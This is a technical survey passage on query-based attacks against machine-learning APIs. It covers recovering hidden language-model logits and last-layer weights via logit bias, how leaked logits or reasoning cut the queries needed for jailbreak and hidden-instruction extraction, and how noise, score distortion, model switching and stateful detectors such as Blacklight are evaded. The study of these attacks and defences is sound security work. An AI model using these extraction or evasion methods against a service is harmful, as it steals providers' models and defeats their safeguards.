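An attacker who can set a logit bias can recover scores that the API hides. If the model always picks the token with the highest logit, the attacker only needs to see which token it picked. For example, if the model picks "cat" when the bias on "ship" is 4.9 but picks "ship" when the bias is 5.1, the gap between their logits is about 5. Binary search halves the remaining range with each query, so if the gap could be anything up to 100, ten queries narrow it to about 0.1 and 20 queries to about 0.0001.

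Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, developed faster methods. If the API returns the five highest log-probabilities, the attacker doesn't have to search. They add a large bias B to four hidden tokens, which brings these into the top five alongside the usual winner R. If y stands for a log-probability in the reply, the gap between R and a hidden token i is

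z_R − zᵢ = y_R − yᵢ + B,

so each query reveals four logits.

Even a very restricted API leaks scores. Suppose it returns only the winner's log-probability and allows no bias except −1. Applying this bias to a losing token of probability p raises the winner's log-probability slightly, from y to y′, and

p = (1 − e^(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e).

For a token with a probability of 1%, the rise is about 0.006.

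| What the reply contains | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision | Queries for 100,000 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | Compare with the usual winner | 0.25 | 23.0 | 25,000 |
| Top log-probability only | Bias of −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 100,000 |
| Chosen token only | Binary search, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 | 1,000,000 |
| Chosen token only | Best search over many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 | 370,000 |

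The best search gets nearly five bits of information from each query because it biases many tokens at once, and the reply shows which of them scored highest. Carlini and colleagues calculate that any method would need at least half as many queries.

Ilyas and colleagues' ImageNet attacks needed more than 200 times as many queries when the scores were hidden. But if a language model accepts logit bias, an attacker who sees only labels can recover each score with a few queries.

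The number of queries can also understate how much information an attacker receives. Carlini and colleagues use logit bias to make the model repeat one token m times, and they read four new logits at each repetition, so a single query reveals 4m logits.

### The model's width and last layer

Carlini and colleagues used recovered logits to measure the width of language models, which companies had kept secret. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a fixed matrix W to get one logit per token. The width is h, and it is much smaller than the vocabulary. The open LLaMA models, for example, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

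Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same h columns of W. If h were 2, an attacker could collect the logits that follow two different prompts, and the logits after any other prompt would be a weighted sum of those two lists. With a width of 2,048, every list after the first 2,048 is a weighted sum of earlier ones. Rounding errors blur this cut-off, so the attacker computes singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and looks for the sharpest drop. On five of six open models, this gave the width to within one. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model uses only 757 directions at its normal precision.

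The same calculation recovers the last layer as W · G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. The attacker learns which space the columns of W span but not the columns themselves. No number of queries can determine G, because a model with a transformed last layer and matching changes in its earlier layers would give identical replies.

To find the width h, the attacker needs slightly more than h logits after each of slightly more than h prompts. At four logits per query, that takes about h²/4 queries, or 262,000 for a width of 1,024. Recovering the last layer takes more queries because the attacker needs a logit for every token in the vocabulary after each prompt.

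| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for these tests and confirmed all five widths, but asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the last two. Their headline estimate of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo applies only to the cheaper of the two versions.

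The attack on ada's last layer used up to 20 million queries and cost $4. At the 2018 image-API price, that many queries would have cost $48,000. Attackers can afford to send language models numbers of queries that would be too expensive elsewhere, so a company can't rely on price alone to limit queries.

One layer isn't enough to run the model or compute its gradients, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it. They also saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the previous layer, although attackers can do this with small ReLU networks.

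After learning of the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues estimate that forbidding customers to use logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens would prevent the attack. A company could also cap the number of logit-bias queries for any one prompt, but it would have to count them across all customers, because one attacker can use many accounts.

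### Bits per query

Kaneko and Baldwin propose a general exchange rate between the information in a reply and the number of queries. Let T be what the attacker wants to know, Z the reply, and I the mutual information between them, which is the average number of bits that one reply reveals about T. According to their theorem, an attacker who accepts a probability ε of being wrong (not the perturbation bound here) needs at least

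N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. They compared this with attacks on seven language models, which tried to get harmful answers, hidden instructions or text that the model was supposed to have forgotten. Attackers who saw only the text of the answers needed about a thousand queries. Seeing logits as well reduced this to about a hundred, and seeing the model's reasoning reduced it to a few dozen.

For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leak. On logarithmic scales, the slopes for the seven models lay between −0.97 and −1.03, close to the formula's prediction of −1. Attacks that ignored earlier replies had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26. Making the model's word choices less random also reduced the leak and raised the number of queries.

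However, the theorem is wrong as stated. Suppose the secret is a yes-or-no fact, equally likely either way, and one reply reveals it exactly. The reply carries one bit, so I = 1. The attacker is certain after a single query, but the formula requires ten queries for ε = 0.001.

The mistake is near the end of the proof. For a yes-or-no secret, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

N · I ≥ H(T) − h(ε),

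where H(T) is the attacker's uncertainty at the start, in bits, and h(ε) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. Kaneko and Baldwin point out that the remaining uncertainty is less than log₂(1/ε) and conclude that N · I must be at least log₂(1/ε). This doesn't follow. Substituting log₂(1/ε) for h(ε) gives N · I ≥ H(T) − log₂(1/ε), and for a yes-or-no secret and a small ε the right-hand side is negative. The correct minimum is (1 − h(ε))/I if both answers are equally likely, and it never exceeds 1/I, however small ε is.

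Fano's inequality is more useful for longer secrets. For K equally likely possibilities, Kaneko and Baldwin also derive

N ≥ [(1 − ε) · log₂K − 1] / I.

With ε = 0.01 and one bit per reply, recovering a 100-bit secret takes at least 98 queries. The secret's length accounts for nearly all of them, since log₂(1/ε) is less than 7.

The number of queries needed does grow with log(1/ε) when replies are noisy. If each reply to the yes-or-no question is independently wrong 10% of the time, the attacker can never be certain, and each tenfold reduction in the risk of error takes roughly the same number of extra queries. But the formula still doesn't give the minimum. Each reply carries 0.53 bits, so the formula requires at least 19 queries for ε = 0.001, while a majority vote over nine replies is wrong less than once in a thousand times.

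Wald's sequential test, which Kaneko and Baldwin use in their second theorem, does better still. The attacker keeps a tally of the evidence and stops once one answer is far enough ahead. In this example, waiting for a lead of four replies takes five queries on average. In general, the expected number of queries is about log₂(1/ε)/D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of replies differs between the two answers.

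Kaneko and Baldwin treat D and I as equal to within a factor of two. This fails when replies are nearly exact, because D has no upper limit while I is at most one bit for a yes-or-no secret. If each reply leaks very little, D is about 4I. The number of queries needed is then inversely proportional to the leak, as in the experiments, but is about a quarter of what the formula requires. For noisy replies, the formula is therefore better read as an estimate of how many queries are enough. Even this assumes that the noise is fresh each time. If a service always gives the same reply to a query, an attacker learns nothing by repeating it.

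The theorem also concerns guessing a fact, whereas in some of the experiments the attacker wants a harmful answer and has to find a prompt that produces one. Leaked information can't help if no such prompt exists, and if the first prompt works, the attacker can see that at once. The experiments are good evidence that hiding logits and reasoning made these particular attacks take tens of times more queries, but they don't establish how many a better attack would need.

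### What the top 20 scores leave out

APIs that offer log-probabilities usually stop at the top 5 or the top 20. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculate how much this hides. They take all the probability distributions that fit a given reply and find the largest possible disagreement between two of them, meaning the biggest difference in the probability they assign to any set of tokens. If the API returns only relative scores, this is

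U = (V − K) · e^τ / (Z + (V − K) · e^τ),

where V is the size of the vocabulary, K is the number of visible scores, τ is the lowest of them and Z is the sum of e^z over the visible tokens. This allows for the extreme case in which every hidden token scores as high as the lowest visible one.

For a small Qwen3 model with 151,936 tokens, U averaged 0.908 at K = 20 and was still 0.809 at K = 100. But many APIs return log-probabilities, so a customer can add up the visible probabilities and see how much is missing. The disagreement at K = 20 then averages 0.176. Both results are for a single reply at each position, but an attacker with logit bias can bring hidden tokens into the top 20 and read their scores.

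Hiding scores does even less to protect a model's capabilities. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3 on school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, and then tried to transfer this gain to an untrained copy. The copy acquired 12% of the gain by learning from the top-K scores, 56% from all the scores, and 96% from the model's written solutions, which a company can't withhold because customers are paying for that text.

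### A leak through rounding

In exact arithmetic, adding the same number to all of a model's logits changes neither the log-probabilities nor the choice of token. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding can reveal that number, even if the API returns only the chosen token. In the 32-bit format they study, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two, so rounding is coarser just above 32 than just below it.

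Suppose "cat" has a logit of 30 and "dog" has 28. The attacker adds a bias of 2 to "cat" and very slightly more than 4 to "dog". Both totals round to exactly 32, and "cat" wins if the software breaks ties that way. If both logits had been an eighth lower, "dog" would have won, because the totals would have been just under 32, where rounding is fine enough to keep "dog" slightly ahead.

An attacker can recover a logit exactly in at most 52 queries by repeating such comparisons. The proof assumes that the model computes the same logits every time and always picks the token whose logit plus bias is highest, and that the attacker knows the logit's approximate range. An adaptive version worked on all 128 test prompts for a small Qwen3 model in each of three programs for running language models. The recovered logit is of little use by itself, but it reveals a part of the last layer that relative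 logits do not. In Chen and Gong's tests, subtracting the highest logit from all of them before adding the bias removed the leak.

### What companies return now

OpenAI's reference page still lists logit bias and up to 20 log-probabilities per token, but support varies by model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't offer log-probabilities or let customers change the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probability settings from any request in which the model reasons before answering. GPT-6.1 Sol always reasons, but customers can turn reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna.

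The model's reasoning helped attackers most in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, but attackers can't always read it. When GPT-5.6 customers don't let OpenAI store their conversations, OpenAI returns the reasoning encrypted. Customers can send it back with the next message but can't read it.

Companies don't always restrict log-probabilities and logit bias together. A developer who tested an earlier model, gpt-5-chat-latest, reported in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* that it rejected log-probabilities but accepted logit bias and temperature. A binary search needs only logit bias and temperature.

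Since June 2026, OpenAI has let customers request moderation scores for both the prompt and the answer as part of the reply. A separate model produces these scores, but an attacker may still use them to tell which attempts are closer to succeeding.

Google's PaLM-2 API was among those vulnerable to Carlini and colleagues' attack before Google changed the API. In the later thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a developer got an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. The request went through an OpenAI-compatible interface, so Google's own interface may have behaved differently.

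### What honest users lose

These settings have ordinary uses. Carlini and colleagues list research that uses logit bias to keep a model's output in a required form or to imitate the effects of further training. Replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens would preserve only some of these uses.

Log-probabilities are useful to people who need to know how confident a model is. In *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, a developer needed finely graded probabilities to measure how well a model separated real news from fake. They asked the model to write its probability to ten decimal places but got values such as 0.96 and 0.2. The probability a model writes can also differ from the one it assigns to its answer.

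Changes in support can break existing software too. Developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that several models returned a log-probability for the chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. They couldn't tell whether OpenAI had withdrawn the feature or the error was a bug.

Auditors may lose the most when a model's API returns only text. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of starting its answer to some prompt with a particular dangerous token. With log-probabilities, an auditor can measure that chance in a query or two, using a logit bias if the token isn't among those shown. With only text, the auditor needs about 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing the token at least once.

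If a company withholds both log-probabilities and logit bias, attackers too have to estimate probabilities by sampling text. Estimating a probability of 1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 samples, compared with about ten queries for a binary search of similar precision using logit bias. If the company hides only log-probabilities, an attacker needs only about 15 times as many queries for each score as with log-probabilities available. A company could withhold both from the public and still give approved auditors access to them.

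## Randomised outputs and models that change

A company that doesn't want to withhold scores can make them less useful to attackers by returning slightly wrong scores or repeatedly changing the model that produces them. Attackers can often undo such defences with a roughly predictable number of extra queries.

### Adding noise to the picture

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every picture before classifying it. At σ = 0.02, which typically moves each colour value by about five levels out of 255, the noise lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on unattacked ImageNet pictures from 74.9% to 73.0%.

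An attacker who estimates gradients compares the reply for a picture x with the reply for x + μu, where u is a random direction and μ is the size of the step. If g is the gradient, the difference between the two noisy replies is approximately

μ(g·u) + σ(g·v₁ − g·v₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are the defender's noise patterns. The first term is the slope that the attacker wants to measure, and its typical size is μ‖g‖. The rest is error, of about σ‖g‖ per reply. Averaging n replies reduces the error to σ‖g‖/√n, which matches the signal when

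n = (σ/μ)².

The gradient cancels out, so the number of queries rises by the same factor for steep and flat classifiers and for images of any size. With noise of σ = 0.02 and a step of μ = 0.001, the attacker needs about 400 times as many queries. NES, the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, uses a step of this size, so its median of 11,550 queries on ImageNet would rise to about 4.6 million, which would cost about $11,000 at the 2018 price.

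The attacker can measure 400 times as many random directions once each instead of querying the same picture 400 times. This works just as well, because the errors cancel when the attacker adds up the results. The attacker may also not need such an accurate estimate. With no extra queries per step, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients falls by a factor of about 20, so 20 times as many steps make the same progress, as long as the perturbation bound leaves room for the wasted movement.

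Attackers can save far more by taking larger steps. At μ = 0.01, the factor drops from 400 to 4, and the NES attack would cost about $110. But the step can't grow indefinitely, because the score changes roughly linearly only over short distances. In ImageNet tests by Qin and colleagues, increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

Qin and colleagues used the small step in their own tests of averaging. With σ = 0.02, μ = 0.001, a perturbation bound of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, NES failed on 48.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Averaging ten replies and allowing 100,000 queries reduced this only to 34.2%. They concluded that averaging has a limited effect, but ten replies are far fewer than 400. In a separate comparison, they tuned the step and the averaging for each attack, and NES failed on 5% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 1% without noise. Noise stopped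 some other attacks much more often, but an attacker can choose one that works. On ImageNet, Square Attack failed on 10.1% of pictures.

Qin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of queries, which grows roughly as the square of σ/μ. But as Fu and colleagues point out, a defender needs a lower bound.

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) argues that even unlimited averaging would mislead the attacker, because a network's average output on noisy copies of a picture differs from its output on the clean one. The paper's example is the function xᵀx, whose average is too high by dσ², where d is the number of input values and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For a 224×224 colour picture at σ = 0.01, that is about 15. However, the error in this example is the same for every picture, so it disappears when the attacker subtracts one output from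 another. The attacker also doesn't need to recover the noiseless classifier, since the deployed one adds noise.

### Searches that get stuck

Random search is more sensitive to noise than gradient estimation, because each step depends on whether a single comparison of margins comes out the right way. For small Gaussian steps, the chance of a wrong answer is

(1/π) · arctan(√2 · σ/μ).

At σ = 0.02, this is 49% for a step of 0.001, 39% for 0.01 and 9% for 0.1. A wrong answer can also affect later steps. If noise makes a poor picture look good, the attacker compares later pictures with its misleadingly low margin and rejects real improvements.

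This probably explains why averaging helps search attacks even when it uses part of a fixed query budget. In tests by Qin and colleagues with 10,000 queries in total, averaging ten replies reduced Square Attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 30.1% to 12.1%. For NES on ImageNet, averaging slightly raised the failure rate, from 76.2% to 78.1%.

Input noise also hinders label-only attacks, which spend most of their queries close to the decision boundary. Byun and colleagues found that noise of σ = 0.01 changed the label on about a quarter of the queries from four such attacks, but on only 2% of clean images. A single wrong label can send a binary search into the wrong half of the range. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 bound of 1 and 10,000 queries, noise cut HopSkipJump's success rate from 89.2% to 22.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 91.3% to 90.6%. With up to 200,000 queries, the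 attack's success rate against the noisy model was 31.0%, or 46.6% if the attacker took a majority vote over 20 replies for each input.

In ImageNet tests, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 87.9% to 10.0% with 20,000 queries. Averaging ten replies barely helped the two score-based attacks tested with it.

### Noise inside the network

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to the values passed between a network's layers. The calculation is similar, but the error now depends on how strongly the score responds to those internal values. The ratio σ/μ becomes

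(σ · ‖gradient at the noisy layer‖) / (μ · ‖gradient at the input‖).

A defender can therefore choose a layer where noise disrupts the attacker a lot for a given loss of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also found that this ratio rises as an image moves towards an adversarial example, so the noise has more effect as the attack proceeds.

How much this defence improves on input noise depends on the network. The table shows accuracy after 10,000 Square Attack queries, with the noise set so that both defences have nearly the same accuracy when not under attack.

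| Dataset and network | Accuracy without attack | Input noise | Internal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 94.9% | 27.1% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 71.2–71.4% | 17.8% | 22.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 78.4–78.5% | 39.8% | 41.5% |

Averaging also works against noise added inside the model. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with this defence, accuracy was 54.5% after 1,000 Square Attack queries. When the attacker averaged ten replies, accuracy fell to 37.3% with the same query budget and to 21.1% with 10,000 queries.

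Noise adds more protection to a model that is already fairly robust. On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues measured a ResNet-20's accuracy under Square Attack as 32.5% with adversarial training alone, 37.6% with internal noise alone and 77.8% with both. One likely reason is that an attacker needs more of the allowed perturbation to fool an adversarially trained model, which leaves less room for steps in the wrong direction.

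### Scores that point the wrong way

A defender can also mislead a search without randomness. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence, AAA, that changes the returned scores so that the margin seems to grow when it is shrinking. AAA divides the possible margins, measured in logits, into intervals of length 6 and reverses the direction of change within each one. If the true margin falls from 5 to 1, the reported margin rises from about 1 to 5. An attacker who keeps only apparent improvements therefore rejects the real ones, unless a single step is large enough to reach the next interval.

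AAA never changes the predicted label, so accuracy on unperturbed inputs stays the same. It also adjusts the returned confidences to match the classifier's accuracy more closely. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, 2,500 Square Attack queries reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to 0.09%, while a classifier with AAA kept 80.59%. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, accuracy under attack was 9.25% without AAA and 62.51% with it.

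An attacker who knows about the reversal can look for increases in the reported margin instead of decreases. Chen and colleagues tried this with 100 queries, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. They then proposed a second version of the defence, in which the reported margin follows a sine wave, and it kept accuracy at 76.41% in the same test. Fu and colleagues got past both versions with a longer attack. Their attacker tries to lower the margin until 23 steps in a row bring no progress, then tries to raise it, and switches back when progress stops again.

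Their own defence, Dashed Line Defense, is meant to withstand this tactic. It also uses intervals of length 6, but cuts each one into narrow slices. In alternate slices, the reported margin falls with the true margin or rises as the true margin falls. For a true margin r between 0 and 6, the two formulas are

upper branch: 1.8 + 0.7r

lower branch: 1.8 − 0.3r.

An attacker who lands on the lower branch sees a low value, and any further progress in the same interval looks like a step back. The next table gives the share of correctly classified ImageNet images that a WideResNet-50 still got right after 2,500 Square Attack queries at ε = 0.05.

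| Defence | No attack | Ordinary search | Switching direction | Accepting half of worse steps | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 5.9% | 36.4% | 58.1% |
| Input noise, σ = 0.02 | 95.8% | 53.3% | 55.7% | 53.1% | 56.2% |
| AAA, reversed | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% | 70.8% | 61.9% |
| AAA, sine wave | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 72.3% | 71.9% | 64.8% | 60.9% |

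Simulated annealing accepts worse steps with a probability that falls over time. It was the most successful of the four tactics against Dashed Line Defense, but it is a poor attack. Even the undefended classifier kept 58.1% accuracy against it, so the 60.9% with Dashed Line Defense is due more to the weakness of the attack than to the strength of the defence.

An attacker who knows the formulas can do much better. Within an interval, the lower branch gives values up to 1.8 and the upper branch from 1.8 to 6, so the attacker can tell from the reported margin which formula to reverse. If the service reports 0.6, the true margin is (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 = 4. If it reports 4.6, the true margin is (4.6 − 1.8)/0.7, which is also 4. One reply is enough to recover the true margin, so the attacker can run an ordinary search as if there were no defence. Fu and colleagues didn't test this attack. The defence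 depends on keeping the interval length and the slopes secret, and an attacker could try to work them out from the jumps in the reported margin.

They also prove that ordinary search rarely succeeds against a version that picks the branch at random, provided the margin starts at 6 or more and every step changes it by less than 0.5. The chance of success is then at most 1 in 2,048, however many queries the attacker makes. In the experiment, ordinary search beat this version on 29.8% of pictures, so the conditions evidently don't hold for many pictures or steps.

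The distortion harms honest users by changing their confidence scores, even though their labels stay the same. With two labels, a margin of 4 means a confidence of 98%, but a user who is given a margin of 0.6 instead sees 65%.

### Gradient confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses the classifier's own gradients to choose how to distort the probabilities it returns. For each picture, the defence looks for probabilities whose apparent gradient points as far as possible from the true one, while keeping the label the same and limiting the total change. It makes each reply about 15% slower.

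The tests used 1,000 images from each dataset, a limit of 1,000 queries and an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. Square Attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and from 97.9% to 33.8% on an ImageNet vision transformer, with no loss of accuracy on either model. AAA did better on the vision transformer, reducing the attack's success rate to 26.7%. The total change in probabilities averaged 0.58 on ImageNet, above the nominal limit of 0.5. A change of that size could lower the confidence in a label from 90% to 61%.

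Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive versions of Square Attack on the vision transformer. Averaging ten replies gave a success rate of 24.0%, and switching direction gave 30.1%. The corresponding figures for AAA were 21.9% and 40.5%. They argue correctly that averaging can remove random errors but not a fixed bias. Averaging is therefore a weak test of a defence without randomness, which returns the same reply every time. Direction switching suits AAA's repeating pattern, so neither tactic targets gradient confusion.

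The measured bias also seems too small to explain all of the protection. Over 100 Square Attack steps on ten CIFAR-10 images, the apparent direction differed from the true one by about 25 to 28 degrees on average. A step 28 degrees off still makes 88% as much progress as one in the true direction, and NES succeeds with estimates almost at right angles to the gradient.

### Attackers who ignore the scores

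Defences that change scores but keep labels can't stop an attacker who looks only at labels. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this for AAA using a label-only attack called SignFlip. Under this attack, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 kept 20.5% accuracy without a defence and 20.4% with AAA. Input noise raised accuracy under attack to 85.5%, but reduced accuracy on unattacked images from 97.7% to 93.5%.

Chen and colleagues regarded label-only attacks as a lesser threat because they then needed thousands of queries. ADBA, a label-only attack from 2024, has since succeeded on about 90% of ImageNet images within 1,000 queries at ε = 0.05. With the same bound and budget, AAA held Square Attack's success rate to 47.1% on a ResNet-50, the best result among the five defences in Javeri and colleagues' comparison, which included their own. An attacker facing AAA could therefore roughly double their success rate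 by ignoring the scores and using only the labels.

Score distortion can also mislead evaluators. Chen and colleagues warn that AAA would raise a model's AutoAttack score without making the model more robust, because the adversarial examples all remain.

### Switching among models

A moving-target defence changes the model itself. The service might choose one of several models at random for each query, or regularly replace its model with a retrained one. Either way, what the attacker learned from earlier replies may no longer apply.

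How much this helps depends on how many adversarial examples the models share. Suppose a service has five models, and an adversarial example for one of them fools each of the others with probability t. If the service picks a model at random, one submission succeeds with probability

(1 + 4t)/5.

Suppose a service answers each query with one of five models chosen at random, and an example that fools one model fools each of the others with probability t. The example then succeeds on a single attempt with probability 0.2 + 0.8t, which is 36% if t is 0.2 and 92% if t is 0.9. Even an example that fools only one model succeeds after five attempts on average, unless the service limits retries. The attacker can also average the replies to repeated queries to estimate the mean score of all five models, and search for an example that fools most of them at once.

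Retraining has the same weakness. An adversarial example found against the old model can be used as a transfer attack on the new one, and it fails only if retraining has changed which inputs the model misclassifies. The bound that Głuch and Urbanke derive from a classifier's accuracy needs a similar condition. Retraining also has to happen before the attack finishes. ADBA used a median of 273 queries, so daily retraining would be too slow to interrupt most attacks.

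Training models to make different mistakes is difficult. Chen and colleagues tested TRS, a set of three CIFAR-10 networks trained so that attacks on one transfer poorly to the others. The set was 88.6% accurate on unattacked pictures, but 2,500 Square Attack queries at ε = 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 23.9%. QueryNet, an attack that trains surrogate models on the replies to its queries, reduced it to 8.5%. TRS combines the three networks' outputs instead of switching among them, and an example can fool the combination without fooling every member. Still, the training evidently left many adversarial examples that fool the combination.

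Byun and colleagues found a similar overlap between separately trained networks. Their noise defence limited six query attacks on ImageNet to an average success rate of 10.0%. A seventh attack, which took its search directions from two smaller networks trained on other pictures, succeeded 61.2% of the time within 5,000 queries. It used the ℓ∞ norm and the others used ℓ2, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Noise does even less against a pure transfer attack, because the attacker does all the searching on a surrogate.

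### Noise that stays the same

A service can prevent attackers from averaging out its noise over repeated queries by fixing the noise for each input, for example by computing it from the picture and a secret key. The same picture then always gets the same reply. Fu and colleagues avoid randomness in Dashed Line Defense partly because an attacker could repeat a query until both values appeared if the service chose between the two branches by a coin toss. They say this would take five queries on average, but the correct average is three, because the second value takes two more queries on average after the first reply.

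Fixing the noise for each picture doesn't stop an attacker from averaging it out over near-copies. Changing one colour value by one level hardly affects the true score but gives the picture a new noise pattern, and a picture has enough values that the attacker won't run out of copies. Gradient estimation doesn't need deliberate copies, because it already uses a different picture for each query. The factor of (σ/μ)² therefore stays about the same.

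The service could give similar pictures the same noise, but then the noise would cancel out. If the same pattern v applies to both pictures in a comparison, the difference between the replies is

f(x + μu + σv) − f(x + σv),

which measures the slope at a nearby point without any random error. The service can avoid this by returning exactly the same reply throughout a neighbourhood, as the random cells of Głuch and Urbanke do, but their guarantee covers only tiny perturbations.

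Fixed noise also makes a successful attack easier to reuse. An adversarial example close to the boundary that succeeds once will keep succeeding until the service changes the key or the model, whereas with fresh noise it would work only some of the time.

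## Detecting an attack from its pattern of queries

Attackers who estimate gradients or average out noise send many nearly identical pictures, which most honest customers don't do. In *Blacklight* (2020), Li, Shan and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than two random photographs. Stateful defences, which keep a record of past queries, use this similarity to spot an attack in progress.

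### The parts of a stateful defence

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first defence of this kind against adversarial examples. Like its successors, it has five parts:

- The feature extractor turns each picture into a short summary that small changes should hardly affect.
- The query store holds the summaries of earlier queries, either separately for each account or together for all customers.
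- The similarity test measures how far a new summary is from the closest ones in the store.
- The threshold sets how close is too close.
- The action is what the service does next, such as refusing to answer or closing the account.

Feng and colleagues compare four such defences. PIHA is another defence for image classifiers, and IIoT-SDA protects a malware detector.

| Defence | Feature extractor | Query store | Similarity test | Action |
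|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Neural network | Per account | Average distance to the 50 nearest queries | Ban the account |
| Blacklight | Hashes of short runs of pixels | All customers | Distance to the nearest query | Reject the query |
| PIHA | Hash of the picture's local patterns | All customers | Distance to the nearest query | Reject the query |
| IIoT-SDA | Neural network | Per account | Distance to the 11 nearest queries | Reject the query |

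### Banning the account

Chen and colleagues trained a small neural network to turn each CIFAR-10 picture into 256 numbers. The network should give similar numbers to a picture and a rotated, cropped or brightened copy of it, but not to two different pictures. The team set the threshold so that the defence would flag 0.1% of the training pictures if customers sent them all in random order. When the defence flags a query, the service closes the account and clears its record.

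The label-only version of NES succeeded on every picture but triggered an average of 6,377 detections in 325,200 queries. The Boundary Attack triggered 288 in 14,720. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, which is as often as the rule allows, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. In effect, an attacker who doesn't disguise their queries loses one account every 51 queries. At that rate, an attack with ADBA's ImageNet median of 273 queries would use six accounts.

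Attackers can make detections rarer by disguising their queries, which Chen and colleagues call query blinding. The attacker might rotate or brighten each picture before sending it, hoping that the classifier's answer stays the same but the detector no longer matches the picture to earlier queries. The most effective disguise came from a second neural network, trained to produce versions of a picture that differ a lot but keep their label. With this disguise, NES succeeded on 76% of pictures and triggered 97 detections in 13,400 queries, or one every 138. It triggered only 12 detections when the defence compared raw pixels instead of learned summaries, so the summaries did improve detection.

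The defence can't stop an attacker who will accept any mistake on any picture. The classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker who sent it ordinary, unrelated pictures would find an error after about 13 of them.

### Rejecting the query

Because one attacker can use many accounts, Li and colleagues gave Blacklight a single store for all customers and had it reject suspicious queries without banning anyone. For a CIFAR-10 picture, it works as follows:

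1. It rounds the 3,072 colour values to steps of 50 levels, which removes many small changes.
2. It lays the values out in a row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. It combines each run with a secret number and computes a hash, a random-looking code from which nobody can practically work out the run.
4. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
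5. It rejects the query if more than 25 of these hashes also appear in the fingerprint of a single earlier query.

Two pictures with mostly the same runs usually share most of their highest hashes. An attacker who doesn't know the secret number can't tell which runs are in the fingerprint.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image classifiers, allowing up to 100,000 queries per picture. Blacklight detected every attack. Detection took an average of two to seven queries for four of the attacks and 19 to 48 for the Boundary Attack. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures triggered a false alarm.

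The same attackers succeeded on 78% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images against the defence of Chen and colleagues when they switched to a new account after each ban. They succeeded because that defence clears its record after each detection and so flags less than 2% of the attack's queries.

Blacklight is less reliable against very short attacks. Li and colleagues simulated these by keeping only ten evenly spaced queries from each recorded attack. Blacklight still detected at least 91% of the shortened attacks from three of the five methods, but only 48% of those from the Boundary Attack and 31% of those from label-only NES.

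### Waiting for the store to empty

Blacklight can't keep fingerprints forever, so it might clear its store once a day and choose a new secret number. An attacker could stop at each rejection and continue after the next reset. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump, the fastest of the five attacks, would need 1,092 resets on average, or about three years.

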